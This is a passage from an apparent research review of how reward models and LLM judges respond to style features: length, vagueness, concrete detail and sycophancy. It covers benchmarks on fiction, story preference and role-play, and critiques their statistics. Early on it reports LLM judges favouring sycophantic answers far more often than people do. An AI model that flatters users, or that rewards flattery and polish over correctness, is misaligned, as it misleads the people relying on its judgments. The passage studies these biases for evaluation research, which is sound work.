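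The length prompt told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is close to asking for padding. The reward models mostly favoured the longer answers, which people mostly rejected. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. The LLM judges also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

With 100 pairs per feature, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The votes are noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The score for length, 71.9%, implies that voters were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs that had a majority, compared with about 22% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random between two responses would agree 25% of the time, though these voters could also declare a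 tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A second panel might reverse many of these majorities, so part of the miscalibration on length and sycophancy is disagreement among people.

Votes on vagueness were much more consistent, with about 57% unanimous. But the questions needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers cast those votes themselves, and they knew what they were testing.

The choice of questions also limits how widely the results apply. The questions for structure, length and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions stated an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions concerned research on language technology. All were single-turn requests for information or argument, and none was a request for a story or came from someone in distress.

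### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the faults with new training data. They took Skywork comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary comparisons mixed in for structure and jargon, cut average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

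Only the improvements on jargon and vagueness have intervals that exclude zero. The intervals may be wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples, although both include the same pairs. On structure and sycophancy, disagreement with people rose slightly. The reward models had not favoured either feature too much before retraining, and afterwards they favoured both less often than people did.

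Retraining may also have taught the models less about jargon than the result suggests. It lowered their skew rate on jargon from 47.5% to about 22%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. If a model chose the jargon version at random at those rates, regardless of the pair, its miscalibration would fall from about 49% to about 34%, or 15 points. The observed fall was 17 points. The reward models therefore seem to have learned to choose jargon less often overall, with little sign that they learned when people would accept it.

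That fits the training data, since the added jargon is always in the losing response of a synthetic pair. Training on similar pairs for descriptive detail would lower a reward model's score for such detail in the harbour condolence, but probably also in a reply to someone who had asked for a description of a harbour at dawn.

### Specific details in wrong answers

The evidence closest to descriptiveness concerns *concreteness bias*. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) define this in *OffsetBias* as a tendency to give more credit to responses with specific details, including cited authorities, numbers and complex terminology. They built 14 pairs by hand in which the wrong answer contained more of these details, and kept the longer answer in each pair to less than twice the length of the shorter.

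GPT-4o chose correctly 92.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 60.7%. Of the four existing reward models tested, two got every pair right, and the other two scored 71.4% and 57.1%. These are early results from a test of only 14 pairs. Each pair accounts for seven percentage points, and a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 77%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with 500 pairs of responses for which people had already picked the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed specific details from the better response and added some to the worse one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 362 on which it agreed with the human choice. Two doctoral students checked 12 of these and found that in all 12 the rewrite had worked and the better response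 was still better.

The benchmark's main measure is the flip rate, which is the share of a model's correct judgments that become wrong after the rewrite. The table gives results for specific detail and for a separate set of 397 pairs in which the rewriter shifted emotional tone in the same way.

| Model | Type | Flips: specific detail | Flips: emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | LLM judge | 1.4% | 3.0% |
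| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar reward model | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Scalar reward model | 38.2% | 9.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | Language model fine-tuned to judge | 75.1% | 32.7% |

The seven scalar reward models scored between 7.8% and 38.2% on specific detail. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models resist misleading detail because of their capacity and broad knowledge. That advantage may not carry over to the harbour reply, because a model can work out that the daughter wasn't at her father's bedside only from what she wrote.

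Emotional tone reversed between 4.7% and 14.9% of the scalar models' correct judgements, while attractive formatting reversed between 20.4% and 50.2%. A sentimental or cheerful tone therefore seems less likely than formatting to make these models prefer a worse answer. The test provides little evidence about emotional fidelity, though. In one of the benchmark's examples, an answer calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, a numerical comparison that doesn't call for any particular emotion.

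Some flips have nothing to do with the target feature. Zhou and colleagues compare the original pair with a rewritten one and make no second rewrite, so the rewriter's other changes can reverse a close judgement. Over the nine kinds of rewrite that apply to scalar models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243. Its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, and the difference between the two counts was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Its flip rate of 7.9% on specific detail may therefore be mostly noise. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 went from right to wrong on 639 pairs and from wrong to right on 182, which took its accuracy from 79.3% to 64.0%.

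The filter probably also makes the test easier, because it discards pairs that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a filter is hard to avoid, because added detail sometimes turns the worse response into the better one, and a reward model that then switches its preference is correct.

### A taste for vagueness and a taste for detail

Reward models preferred vague answers to specific ones in one set of experiments, but in the other, specific details helped wrong answers score higher than correct ones. Differences between the models cannot fully explain this conflict, because both sets tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. It is one of four reward models that, on average, chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and misplaced detail flipped 18.3% of its correct judgements.

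Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions. To make an answer vaguer, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to cover a wider range of aspects without giving enough detail about any of them. To make it less vague, they asked for depth on the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length, so their test compares breadth with depth. Zhou and colleagues count numbers and technical terms, which can appear in a broad answer as easily as in a deep one. An answer that names eight topics, each with a technical label, could score well on both breadth and technical terms.

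The two kinds of pair also measure different things. The vagueness pairs contain two versions of the same answer, and the result is which one the reward model prefers. In the concreteness pairs, one response is better from the start, and the result is how often details outweigh that advantage. A flip rate of 18.3% means that the model still preferred the better response more than 80% of the time, even after that response had lost its details. The rate doesn't show which version the model would choose if both were equally good.

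Formatting may explain part of the reward models' preference for vague answers. In the only full example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a list of eight labelled topics, while the specific answer is continuous prose. The prompts did not tell GPT-4o to keep the formatting constant, and the same reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of the pairs built to test structure. If many of the vague answers were lists, some of the 61% reflects a preference for lists.

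The subject matter could also contribute. A question about how researchers have studied a topic calls for an overview, so breadth is rewarded more than in a reply to a request for one figure. Neither team tested both features on the same questions, so this remains uncertain.

Another possible explanation is the training data. The Skywork collection includes comparisons from Park and colleagues, who paired good answers with wrong ones that looked more impressive. For about a third of their dataset, a stronger model answered a slightly different question, so its reply tended to be more concrete but off-topic. Reward models trained on these pairs may have learned to penalise specifics in general. Testing the same vagueness pairs on a reward model trained without this data would help show whether they did.

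The two findings are compatible because a reward model can favour both answers that cover more topics and answers that contain more figures. But neither finding predicts how the model would score the harbour reply, which contains many concrete images but nothing specific about the woman or her father.

### Polished answers against correct ones

RM-Bench, as described in *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), provides right and wrong answers to each prompt in varying styles. The prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. The hardest level tests whether a reward model still prefers the right answer when style favours the wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%.

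The most recent results at this level come from *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested five scalar reward models before trying to repair them. The models scored between 44.6% and 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. They are fairly small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), and several date from 2024, so the scores don't show how the strongest current reward models would do.

A model that scores near 50% may still be influenced by style. It could detect many of the errors but often choose the wrong answer because of its style. A model that cannot detect the errors would also score 50% if it had no preference about style, but close to zero if it always followed style. Telling these cases apart requires scores for the same answers in matching styles.

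Liu and colleagues also built a test from people's votes on Arena, using comparisons in which style and preference conflict. The same five reward models agreed with the voters 32.8% of the time on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. This test is closer to the condolence example because it concerns what people prefer and not only whether a fact is right. However, it deliberately includes only votes that went against the average voter's taste for style, so even a reward model that had learned that taste perfectly could score below 50%.

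### Adding description to a story or a condolence

None of these experiments adds sensory description to a response, and none reports separate results for stories or emotional conversations. The double rewrite could be used for both, but its assumptions would hold less well for description than for typos.

Suppose a researcher starts with the plain condolence, "Of course you do. The two of you weren't finished talking," and asks a language model to make it more descriptive. The daughter has said little about the setting, so the model will probably invent details, which may include a bedside. Rewriting the result to be plain again would probably remove the bedside along with the gulls. The false memory would then be in only one of the two versions, and RATE would count its effect on the score as an effect of description. Typo corrections don't cause this problem because they remain in both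 versions. People who have read the conversation would have to check each pair and discard those in which a fact had changed.

The second assumption is doubtful here too. A slightly stiff phrase might pass unnoticed in a plain condolence but sound false in an ornate one, so the same side effect could do more harm in the ornate version.

Even a pair of replies that differed only in description would show only whether a reward model favours description, and some description suits the moment. "Your thumb finds his name before you remember" is more descriptive than the plain reply, and it draws on what the daughter said about picking up her phone. If a reward model raises its score for both that line and the slate-grey tide, it probably favours detail regardless of context. If it raises its score only for the line about the phone, it is responding at least partly to how well the detail fits what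 she said. A researcher would need both kinds of rewrite, with human votes on each, to tell the difference.

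## Fiction benchmarks: can reward models pick the story readers prefer?

The experiments with controlled rewrites left out fiction, but three benchmarks test reward models on whole stories. Each one collects texts written to the same prompt, records which text people preferred, and counts how often a reward model gives that text the highest score. Because the texts differ in many ways at once, these benchmarks can show that a reward model misses something readers value, but they cannot isolate the effect of description or emotional tone.

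### WritingPreferenceBench: pairs scored by trained raters

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether models can tell good writing from writing that is merely correct. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones. Fiction is one of eight genres, alongside poetry, scripts, role-play, humour, non-fiction, promotional writing and functional documents. The functional documents include eulogies, the closest match to the harbour condolence, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

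They made the pairs in four steps:

1. Two creative-writing instructors drafted short briefs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these into full prompts.
2. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt.
3. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.
4. Trained raters scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original and publishable. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

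The scoring guide covers both descriptiveness and fidelity. Raters judged whether descriptions of a setting were vivid and created the right atmosphere, and whether ornate sentences got in the reader's way. For fiction, they also judged whether characters were consistent and their relationships authentic. They combined all this into one score, so a reward model's wrong choice doesn't show which of these qualities it missed.

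Ying and colleagues report average accuracies of 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for LLM judges and 81.8% for generative reward models. They conclude that recognising good writing may require a model to reason explicitly before it chooses. The scores of the individual reward models support this conclusion less clearly than these averages do.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
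| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The 81.8% is one model's score in English. The three generative models average about 65% across both languages, still 12 points above the scalar models. Reasoning alone cannot explain the leading model's result, because RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also reasons before it chooses and scored 25 points lower in English.

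Reasoning did not help the LLM judges either. Across the fourteen that Ying and colleagues tested, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. Other benchmarks give mixed results for generative reward models. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a generative reward model built for training story writers reached 68.3% on expert-annotated stories, against 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, a scalar Skywork model scored 67.7% on writing and a generative one 62.4%. *RMGAP* suggests a possible reason, which is that long pieces of writing vary more in formatting and phrasing, and this may distract generative models.

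At least one scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored well above chance. It got 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, where guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. Among the low scorers, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, and the Skywork model is a general one almost four times its size, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Ying and colleagues' claim that larger scalar models do no better than smaller ones relies partly on these duplicated scores.

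A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because one of the three raters may have disagreed with the label. Ying and colleagues don't report how often a new rater would agree with the label.

The pairs also aren't as well matched for length as the researchers suggest. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this difference, since the medians are 962 and 792. Lengths vary much more among the preferred texts, with a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593. Ying and colleagues see this as a sign that mediocre writing follows formulas while creative writing varies in length. But they don't report how often the longer text was preferred, so part of RM-Mistral-7B's success could come from a preference for length.

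### Small genres and scores below chance

Ying and colleagues stress how unstable the models are across genres. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. These differences may be based on very few pairs. The researchers don't list the number of pairs in each genre, but it can be inferred from the percentages. Almost every score on Chinese poetry is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre has 11 pairs. By the same reasoning, there seem to be 11 pairs of Chinese scripts, 13 of Chinese role-plays, 23 of English scripts, 25 of English poems and 29 of English role-plays.

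These counts are inferred, and they conflict with the researchers' statement that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language. If the counts are right, AceMath-7B's 18.2% means it got two of eleven poetry pairs right. The role-play results are the most relevant to contextual fidelity, since staying in character is much of the task, but with 13 and 29 pairs they are too uncertain to rank the models.

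The same arithmetic suggests that the reward models and the LLM judges scored different sets of pairs. On Chinese fiction, all fourteen judges' scores are consistent with a total of 172 pairs, but none of the seven reward models' scores are. The 52.7% and 53.9% figures are therefore only roughly comparable.

Averages near 50% can also hide strong disagreement with the raters. All fourteen LLM judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, which includes speeches, advertisements and blog posts. They averaged 37.5% there and 66% on Chinese fiction. Judges that couldn't detect quality would score about 50% on both, so in promotional writing these judges must favour a feature that the raters disliked, or one that tends to accompany what they disliked, though the results don't identify the feature.

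More recent judges have done only slightly better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judges, including GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 263 of the pairs. The judges' accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%. Giving them a rubric barely changed their average accuracy, although GPT-5.2's rose by almost five percentage points.

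Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and some judges often changed their preference when the order changed. A judge that always picks the text in the same position is right in exactly one of the two orders, so each such pair contributes 50% to its accuracy. Removing these pairs gives the accuracy on the rest:

accuracy on consistent pairs = (overall accuracy − 0.5 × share of inconsistent pairs) / share of consistent pairs

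DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 58.4% accurate overall and inconsistent on 62% of pairs. Assuming it never declared a tie, it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it kept its preference. Kimi-K2.6 was similarly accurate overall, at 55.9%, but was inconsistent on only 10.6% of pairs and right on about 57% of the others. DeepSeek's main problem was sensitivity to the order of the texts, whereas Kimi had stable preferences that often differed from the raters'.

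### StoryRMB: one preferred story against three others

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents StoryRMB, a benchmark that contains only stories. Each of its 1,133 items has a prompt, one preferred story and three rejected ones. A reward model is correct only if it scores the preferred story above all three others, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The best existing model, GPT-4o acting as a judge, scored 66.3% at picking the preferred story out of four, which is harder than picking from two. If the preferred story has the same odds, k to 1, of beating each rival, the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four stories gives it a k / (k + 3) chance of coming top. A score of 66.3% then gives k = 5.9, or about 86% accuracy on pairs. The eight existing reward models did far worse, with a mean of 27.9%.

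The labels come from three procedures:

- In 509 items, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the other three.
- In 394 items, language models wrote all four stories. Four LLM judges ranked them and largely agreed, and people then checked the ranking.
- In 230 items, language models also wrote all four stories, but the judges disagreed strongly, so people ranked them.

Both of the larger groups have a weakness. Where the LLM judges agreed, annotators kept the judges' ranking if they couldn't decide, so some of these labels may reflect the judges' taste more than readers'. Where a person had written one of the stories, Xia and colleagues presumed it was the best and asked annotators only to verify this. They began with 600 such items and dropped only the 91 that annotators marked as unsure, leaving 509, so annotators apparently never decided that a machine's story was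 better. Asking people to confirm a winner probably produces more agreement than asking them to choose one.

Xia and colleagues grouped the items by the quality that most clearly set the preferred story apart, such as fluency or characterisation. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Type | All items | Fluency | Characterisation | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | Reward model | 14.9% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
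| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 32.7% | 40.0% | 22.8% | 29.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Reward model | 49.7% | 56.4% | 44.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 66.3% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 63.7% |
| StoryReward-Llama | Trained on stories | 61.4% | 53.8% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
| StoryReward-Qwen | Trained on stories | 75.0% | 74.2% | 71.6% | 78.8% |

Ten of the thirteen existing models did better on fluency than on characterisation. The Skywork model scored 40.0% on fluency but only 22.8% on characterisation, which is no better than guessing. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models and LLM judges are sensitive to surface fluency but weaker when a choice requires a deeper understanding of the story. Of their categories, characterisation is the closest to emotional fidelity, because a character's feelings have to fit who the character is.

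But the categories are only a rough guide, because they are based on scores from language models. An item counts as "characterisation" if the preferred story had its clearest lead in the models' scores for characters. The mix of human and machine stories may also differ between categories, and Xia and colleagues don't report it. If more of the preferred stories in the characterisation items are human-written, a bias towards machine-written prose could explain part of the gap.

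Such a bias appears in the results. Existing models did much worse on items where the preferred story was human-written. In a separate check, a common method of scoring stories with a language model picked the preferred story in 94% of the machine-only items and 54% of the others. The 94% is probably inflated, because language models also helped label many of those items.

Xia and colleagues suggest that language models favour text written by language models. Descriptive detail is another possible explanation. The prompt for the machine-written stories asked for sensory detail, including sounds, smells and textures, though it warned against excessive ornament. The people who wrote the competing stories received no such instruction. A reward model that favours description would therefore tend to choose the machine-written story, but so would one that favours polish or a familiar style. Scoring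 the machine-written stories with and without their sensory detail would help to separate these explanations.

QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 scored 14.9% overall at picking the story readers preferred, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four stories. On characterisation, it scored only 9.3%. It must be rewarding something that is more common in the rejected stories.

### Training a reward model on stories

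To improve on these results, Xia and colleagues trained two reward models, both called StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Some pairs used readership figures from Douban, a Chinese website. In others, a language model rewrote a human-written story, and the original counted as the better one.

The version of StoryReward built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the base model. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4%, up from 24.3% for its base model but still below GPT-4o. On characterisation, the two versions gained about 25 and 37 points respectively. The researchers also tested the models in best-of-16 selection on about 100 new prompts. In fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward picked the story that people had ranked lower.

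Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model with human-written continuations as the preferred stories and machine-written ones as the rejected stories. It scored below 30% on StoryRMB, and they suspect that it had learned superficial differences between human and machine prose. They then had a language model write both continuations and showed it the human original for only one of them, which removed most of these differences.

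Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. A reward model that could recognise human prose in general would get all 509 items with a human-written winner right. Even if it guessed on the rest, it would score about 59%. The shortcut must therefore have been something narrower that did not carry over to the benchmark, perhaps a habit of one website's writers or a trace of how the researchers prepared the text.

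The rewritten pairs come unusually close to testing descriptiveness and emotional fidelity. One prompt asked a language model to make plain narration more evocative and poetic. Another asked it to change a passage's emotional tone but keep the events. In both cases, the rewrite became the rejected story, so StoryReward was trained to prefer the plainer prose and the original emotional tone. But the rewrites also replaced human prose with machine prose, so StoryReward may have learned to prefer human writing instead.

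When Xia and colleagues replaced all of the rewritten pairs with other training data, overall accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.9%. Accuracy on creativity fell by almost 11 points, but accuracy on characterisation fell by only 0.3, so there is little sign that the rewritten pairs taught the model to recognise characters who are true to life. Xia and colleagues don't report separate results for each kind of rewrite.

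StoryReward may also have learned to favour a surface feature, varied sentence length. Human writers often mix very short and very long sentences with ordinary ones, and Xia and colleagues measured this with *kurtosis*, a statistic that rises when a few values lie far from the rest. The stories that StoryReward-Qwen chose had a kurtosis 11.8% higher than the labelled winners did. Even among the items it got right, the winning stories had a kurtosis 10.7% above the benchmark's average, so it seems to do better when the winner has unusually varied sentence lengths. The researchers suggest that it uses this variation as a proxy for quality, but they leave a fuller analysis to later work.

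### LitBench: what Reddit readers voted for

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post prompts and others reply with stories. In each pair, the preferred story is the one with more upvotes. The test set has 2,480 comparisons of human-written stories, which average 550 words, and the training set has 43,827 comparisons. The benchmark is still in use, although *EnGRICH* (2026) notes that some test comparisons are repeated, so the test set has fewer than 2,480 distinct pairs.

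Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

| Model | Agreement with votes |
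|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Model trained on LitBench to answer only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge | 73% |
| Model trained on LitBench to reason before it answers | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as an untrained judge | 58% |

Training a model to reason before judging lowered its accuracy by about six points, which weakens the case for explicit reasoning. But the model learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1, so the result may not apply to models that develop their own reasoning during training. Fein and colleagues also found that judges' verdicts were correct more often, by 14.8 points, when their explanations discussed the plot. Most other topics made little difference.

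The Bradley-Terry model's success shows that a scalar reward model can predict readers' choices between stories when it trains on enough of those choices, so the low scores on the other two benchmarks can't be due only to the scalar design. The training data matter too, and most of the reward models tested there trained on general conversations and instructions.

Fein and colleagues also trained small reward models on larger, less filtered datasets to test how much the filtering mattered. Without the rule on posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%. Without the length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Singhal and colleagues found something similar on WebGPT, where a mild tendency in the data also became a strong one in the reward model.

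### From Reddit votes to other readers

High agreement with votes doesn't guarantee high agreement with other readers. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their Bradley-Terry reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. 46 crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the model's higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other one 41% of the time. Excluding the remaining 2%, agreement was about 58%.

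The drop from 78% is large, especially as the reward model had chosen the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories. If its scores tracked these readers' taste well, the readers should have easily picked the higher-scoring story. But stories by the same language models may be so similar that readers have no strong preference. The crowdworkers may also have different tastes from Reddit users, and the new stories differ from the human-written ones in the training data. The experiment changed all of these at once, so their effects can't be separated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse, performing at chance on the same stories.

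The task is difficult partly because an upvote isn't a choice between the two stories, since the voter may never have read the other one. Small vote totals are also noisy. The filters allow a pair in which one story has 14 upvotes and the other 10. If 24 votes were split at random between two equally good stories, the result would be at least this uneven 54% of the time. Many rejected stories have close to the minimum of 10 upvotes, but plenty of winners have far more than 14, so most labels should be more reliable than this.

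Votes also depend on who reads the forum and why they vote. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and research suggesting that people upvote partly for social reasons. The rule on posting times removes one distortion, but it also makes the sample selective by discarding every pair in which the earlier story won. An author's reputation or a story's position on the page could still affect the result.

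Voters on the forum also favour particular kinds of story. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Many losers felt dry and lacked emotional qualities, while others were confusing. This suggests that these voters care about feeling, but not that they check whether it fits the character. A reward model trained on their votes could learn to favour surprise endings, which would suit a comic prompt better than a quiet story about a woman who keeps picking up her phone to ring her dead father. Such habits matter more when researchers use the reward model to train a writing model, as they have since done with LitBench's.

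### What a wrong choice reveals

Low accuracy on these benchmarks shows that a reward model misses something readers value, but does not show what it rewards instead. As with RM-Bench, a score near 50% on pairs is ambiguous. If readers prefer the more descriptive story in half of the pairs, a reward model that always picks the more descriptive story scores the same as one that picks at random, but only the first would push every story towards more description.

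Splitting the results by whether the winning story is the more descriptive one would distinguish the two models. The model that favours description would get every pair with a more descriptive winner right and every other pair wrong, while the random one would score about 50% on both halves. None of the three benchmarks provides such a split for description or emotional tone. The closest results concern story length in LitBench and variation in sentence length in StoryRMB.

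A score far below chance, such as QRM's 14.9%, is more informative because it rules out guessing, but many features could explain it. The rejected stories may be more ornate, longer, more sentimental or more typical of language-model writing, and these features tend to occur together.

Even high accuracy has limits, because it measures how often the preferred story scores higher but not by how much, and the size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model matches the best result on LitBench by picking the right story in 78% of pairs. In those pairs, the right story scores an average of 0.2 points higher. In the other 22%, the wrong story scores an average of two points higher because it is more ornate. Across all pairs, the rejected story would then score about 0.28 points higher on average than the preferred one.

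## Role-play and emotional support: automatic scores compared with human judgement

Readers can judge a story against its prompt alone, but to judge a reply in a conversation they also need to know who is speaking, what the speakers have already said to each other and what the other person wants now. "I'll miss you" suits an affectionate character, but it would ruin a scene with a stern captain who has avoided those words for twenty turns. Someone in distress may want comfort first, and a question or advice a few minutes later.

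A scorer can therefore confuse two kinds of empathy. *Expressed empathy* is the caring language in a reply, such as naming a feeling or offering reassurance. *Fitting empathy*, which is emotional fidelity in a supportive reply, responds to what the person actually feels and needs next. "I'm so sorry, that must be devastating" expresses empathy in any conversation, but whether it fits depends on what the person has said.

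Four studies compare automatic scores with human judgement in dialogue. Only the role-play study tests a wide range of reward models, while the others mostly concern LLM judges and a classifier. None varies descriptive detail separately from other features.

### Staying in character

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a reward model reads a character profile and a conversation, then scores two candidates for the next reply. The better replies come from novels, films and television scripts. Where a source dataset had no competing reply, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one. DeepSeek also removed pairs with obvious faults, and three annotators with at least a master's degree in natural language processing compared the rest. Of one batch of 1,000 pairs, 713 passed DeepSeek's filter and 172 passed the annotators' checks.

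DeepSeek also rephrased the human-written replies so that both replies in a pair had a similar style. This cut the annotators' disagreement rate from 14.2% to 2.8%. Ding and colleagues explain that annotators had sometimes picked the wrong reply because the human-written one looked less polished. If the rephrasing changed only the style, as they intended, style had affected about a tenth of the judgements, even among specialists.

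The benchmark covers seven abilities. For each one, the table gives the average accuracy of the seventeen existing reward models, calculated from their individual scores, and the accuracy of GPT-4o as an LLM judge and of RoleRM, the researchers' own reward model. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Ability | What a good reply does | Existing reward models | GPT-4o | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
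| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity, tone and outlook | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| Narrative | Opens or advances the story, or works in the user's ideas | 60% | 67% | 91% |
| Attractiveness | Holds the user's interest with expressive language | 61% | 68% | 88% |
| Multi-turn coherence | Remembers earlier turns and doesn't contradict them | 62% | 67% | 83% |
| Instruction following | Does what the user asks, or refuses in character | 63% | 71% | 94% |
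| Scene transition | Moves smoothly to another time or place | 64% | 68% | 91% |
| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without breaking the role | 65% | 79% | 92% |

Ding and colleagues describe narrative as the weakest area because most reward models, eleven of the seventeen, score below 65% on it. However, fourteen score below 65% on role consistency. Both are clearly hard for existing models, but the three-point gap between their averages could easily be due to chance, since the percentages imply that there are only 71 pairs for role consistency and 54 for narrative.

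QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, which fell well below chance on StoryRMB, scored 47.4% overall here and 40.9% on role consistency. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 52.0% overall, but the later Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reached 70.1%. The best existing reward model, InternLM2-20B, scored 70.6%. The LLM judges did no better, although their prompt listed the abilities to consider. GPT-4o scored 69.1%, GPT-5 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.2%.

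Reward models average only four points higher on attractiveness than on role consistency. The later Skywork model has a wider gap, at 77.9% and 67.6%, but with so few pairs even that could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that reward models recognise expressive language but miss character.

The benchmark also excludes pairs in which one reply is more vivid and the other more fitting. The annotators kept a pair only if the better reply was superior on at least one criterion and no worse on any other, which rules out pairing a vivid reply that breaks character with a plain one that keeps it. Existing reward models therefore struggle even when the annotators see no trade-off between the replies. The benchmark doesn't test how these models would choose when expressive language conflicts with staying in character.

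### Training on ranked replies

To train RoleRM, Ding and colleagues collected about 35,000 conversations and had annotators rank five candidate replies in each. They told annotators to value natural, vivid and in-character replies and to mark down emotional flatness. They also warned that longer replies are not better and set a penalty for wordy ones, typically those over about 80 words.

Comparing only neighbours in a ranking of five replies gives four training pairs, comparing the best and worst with every other reply gives seven, and using every combination gives ten. Training on neighbours alone did not converge, which Ding and colleagues attribute to weak training signals from replies of similar quality. Annotators also find these comparisons difficult, so the labels are probably noisier. The other two methods worked better, especially after the researchers removed uncertain rankings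 and had several experts recheck the best and worst replies in doubtful cases.

RoleRM's training approach, called Continuous Implicit Preferences, changes the data but keeps the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Despite the name, the model learns only from which reply was chosen, not from how much better it was. The final version also trained on other role-play datasets and on general preference data.

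RoleRM scored 88.3% on average, 17.7 percentage points above the best existing reward model. (The researchers report a gain of "over 24%", which is close to the relative increase.) It scored 90.7% on narrative, up from a previous best of 72.2%, and 80.3% on role consistency, up from 70.4%.

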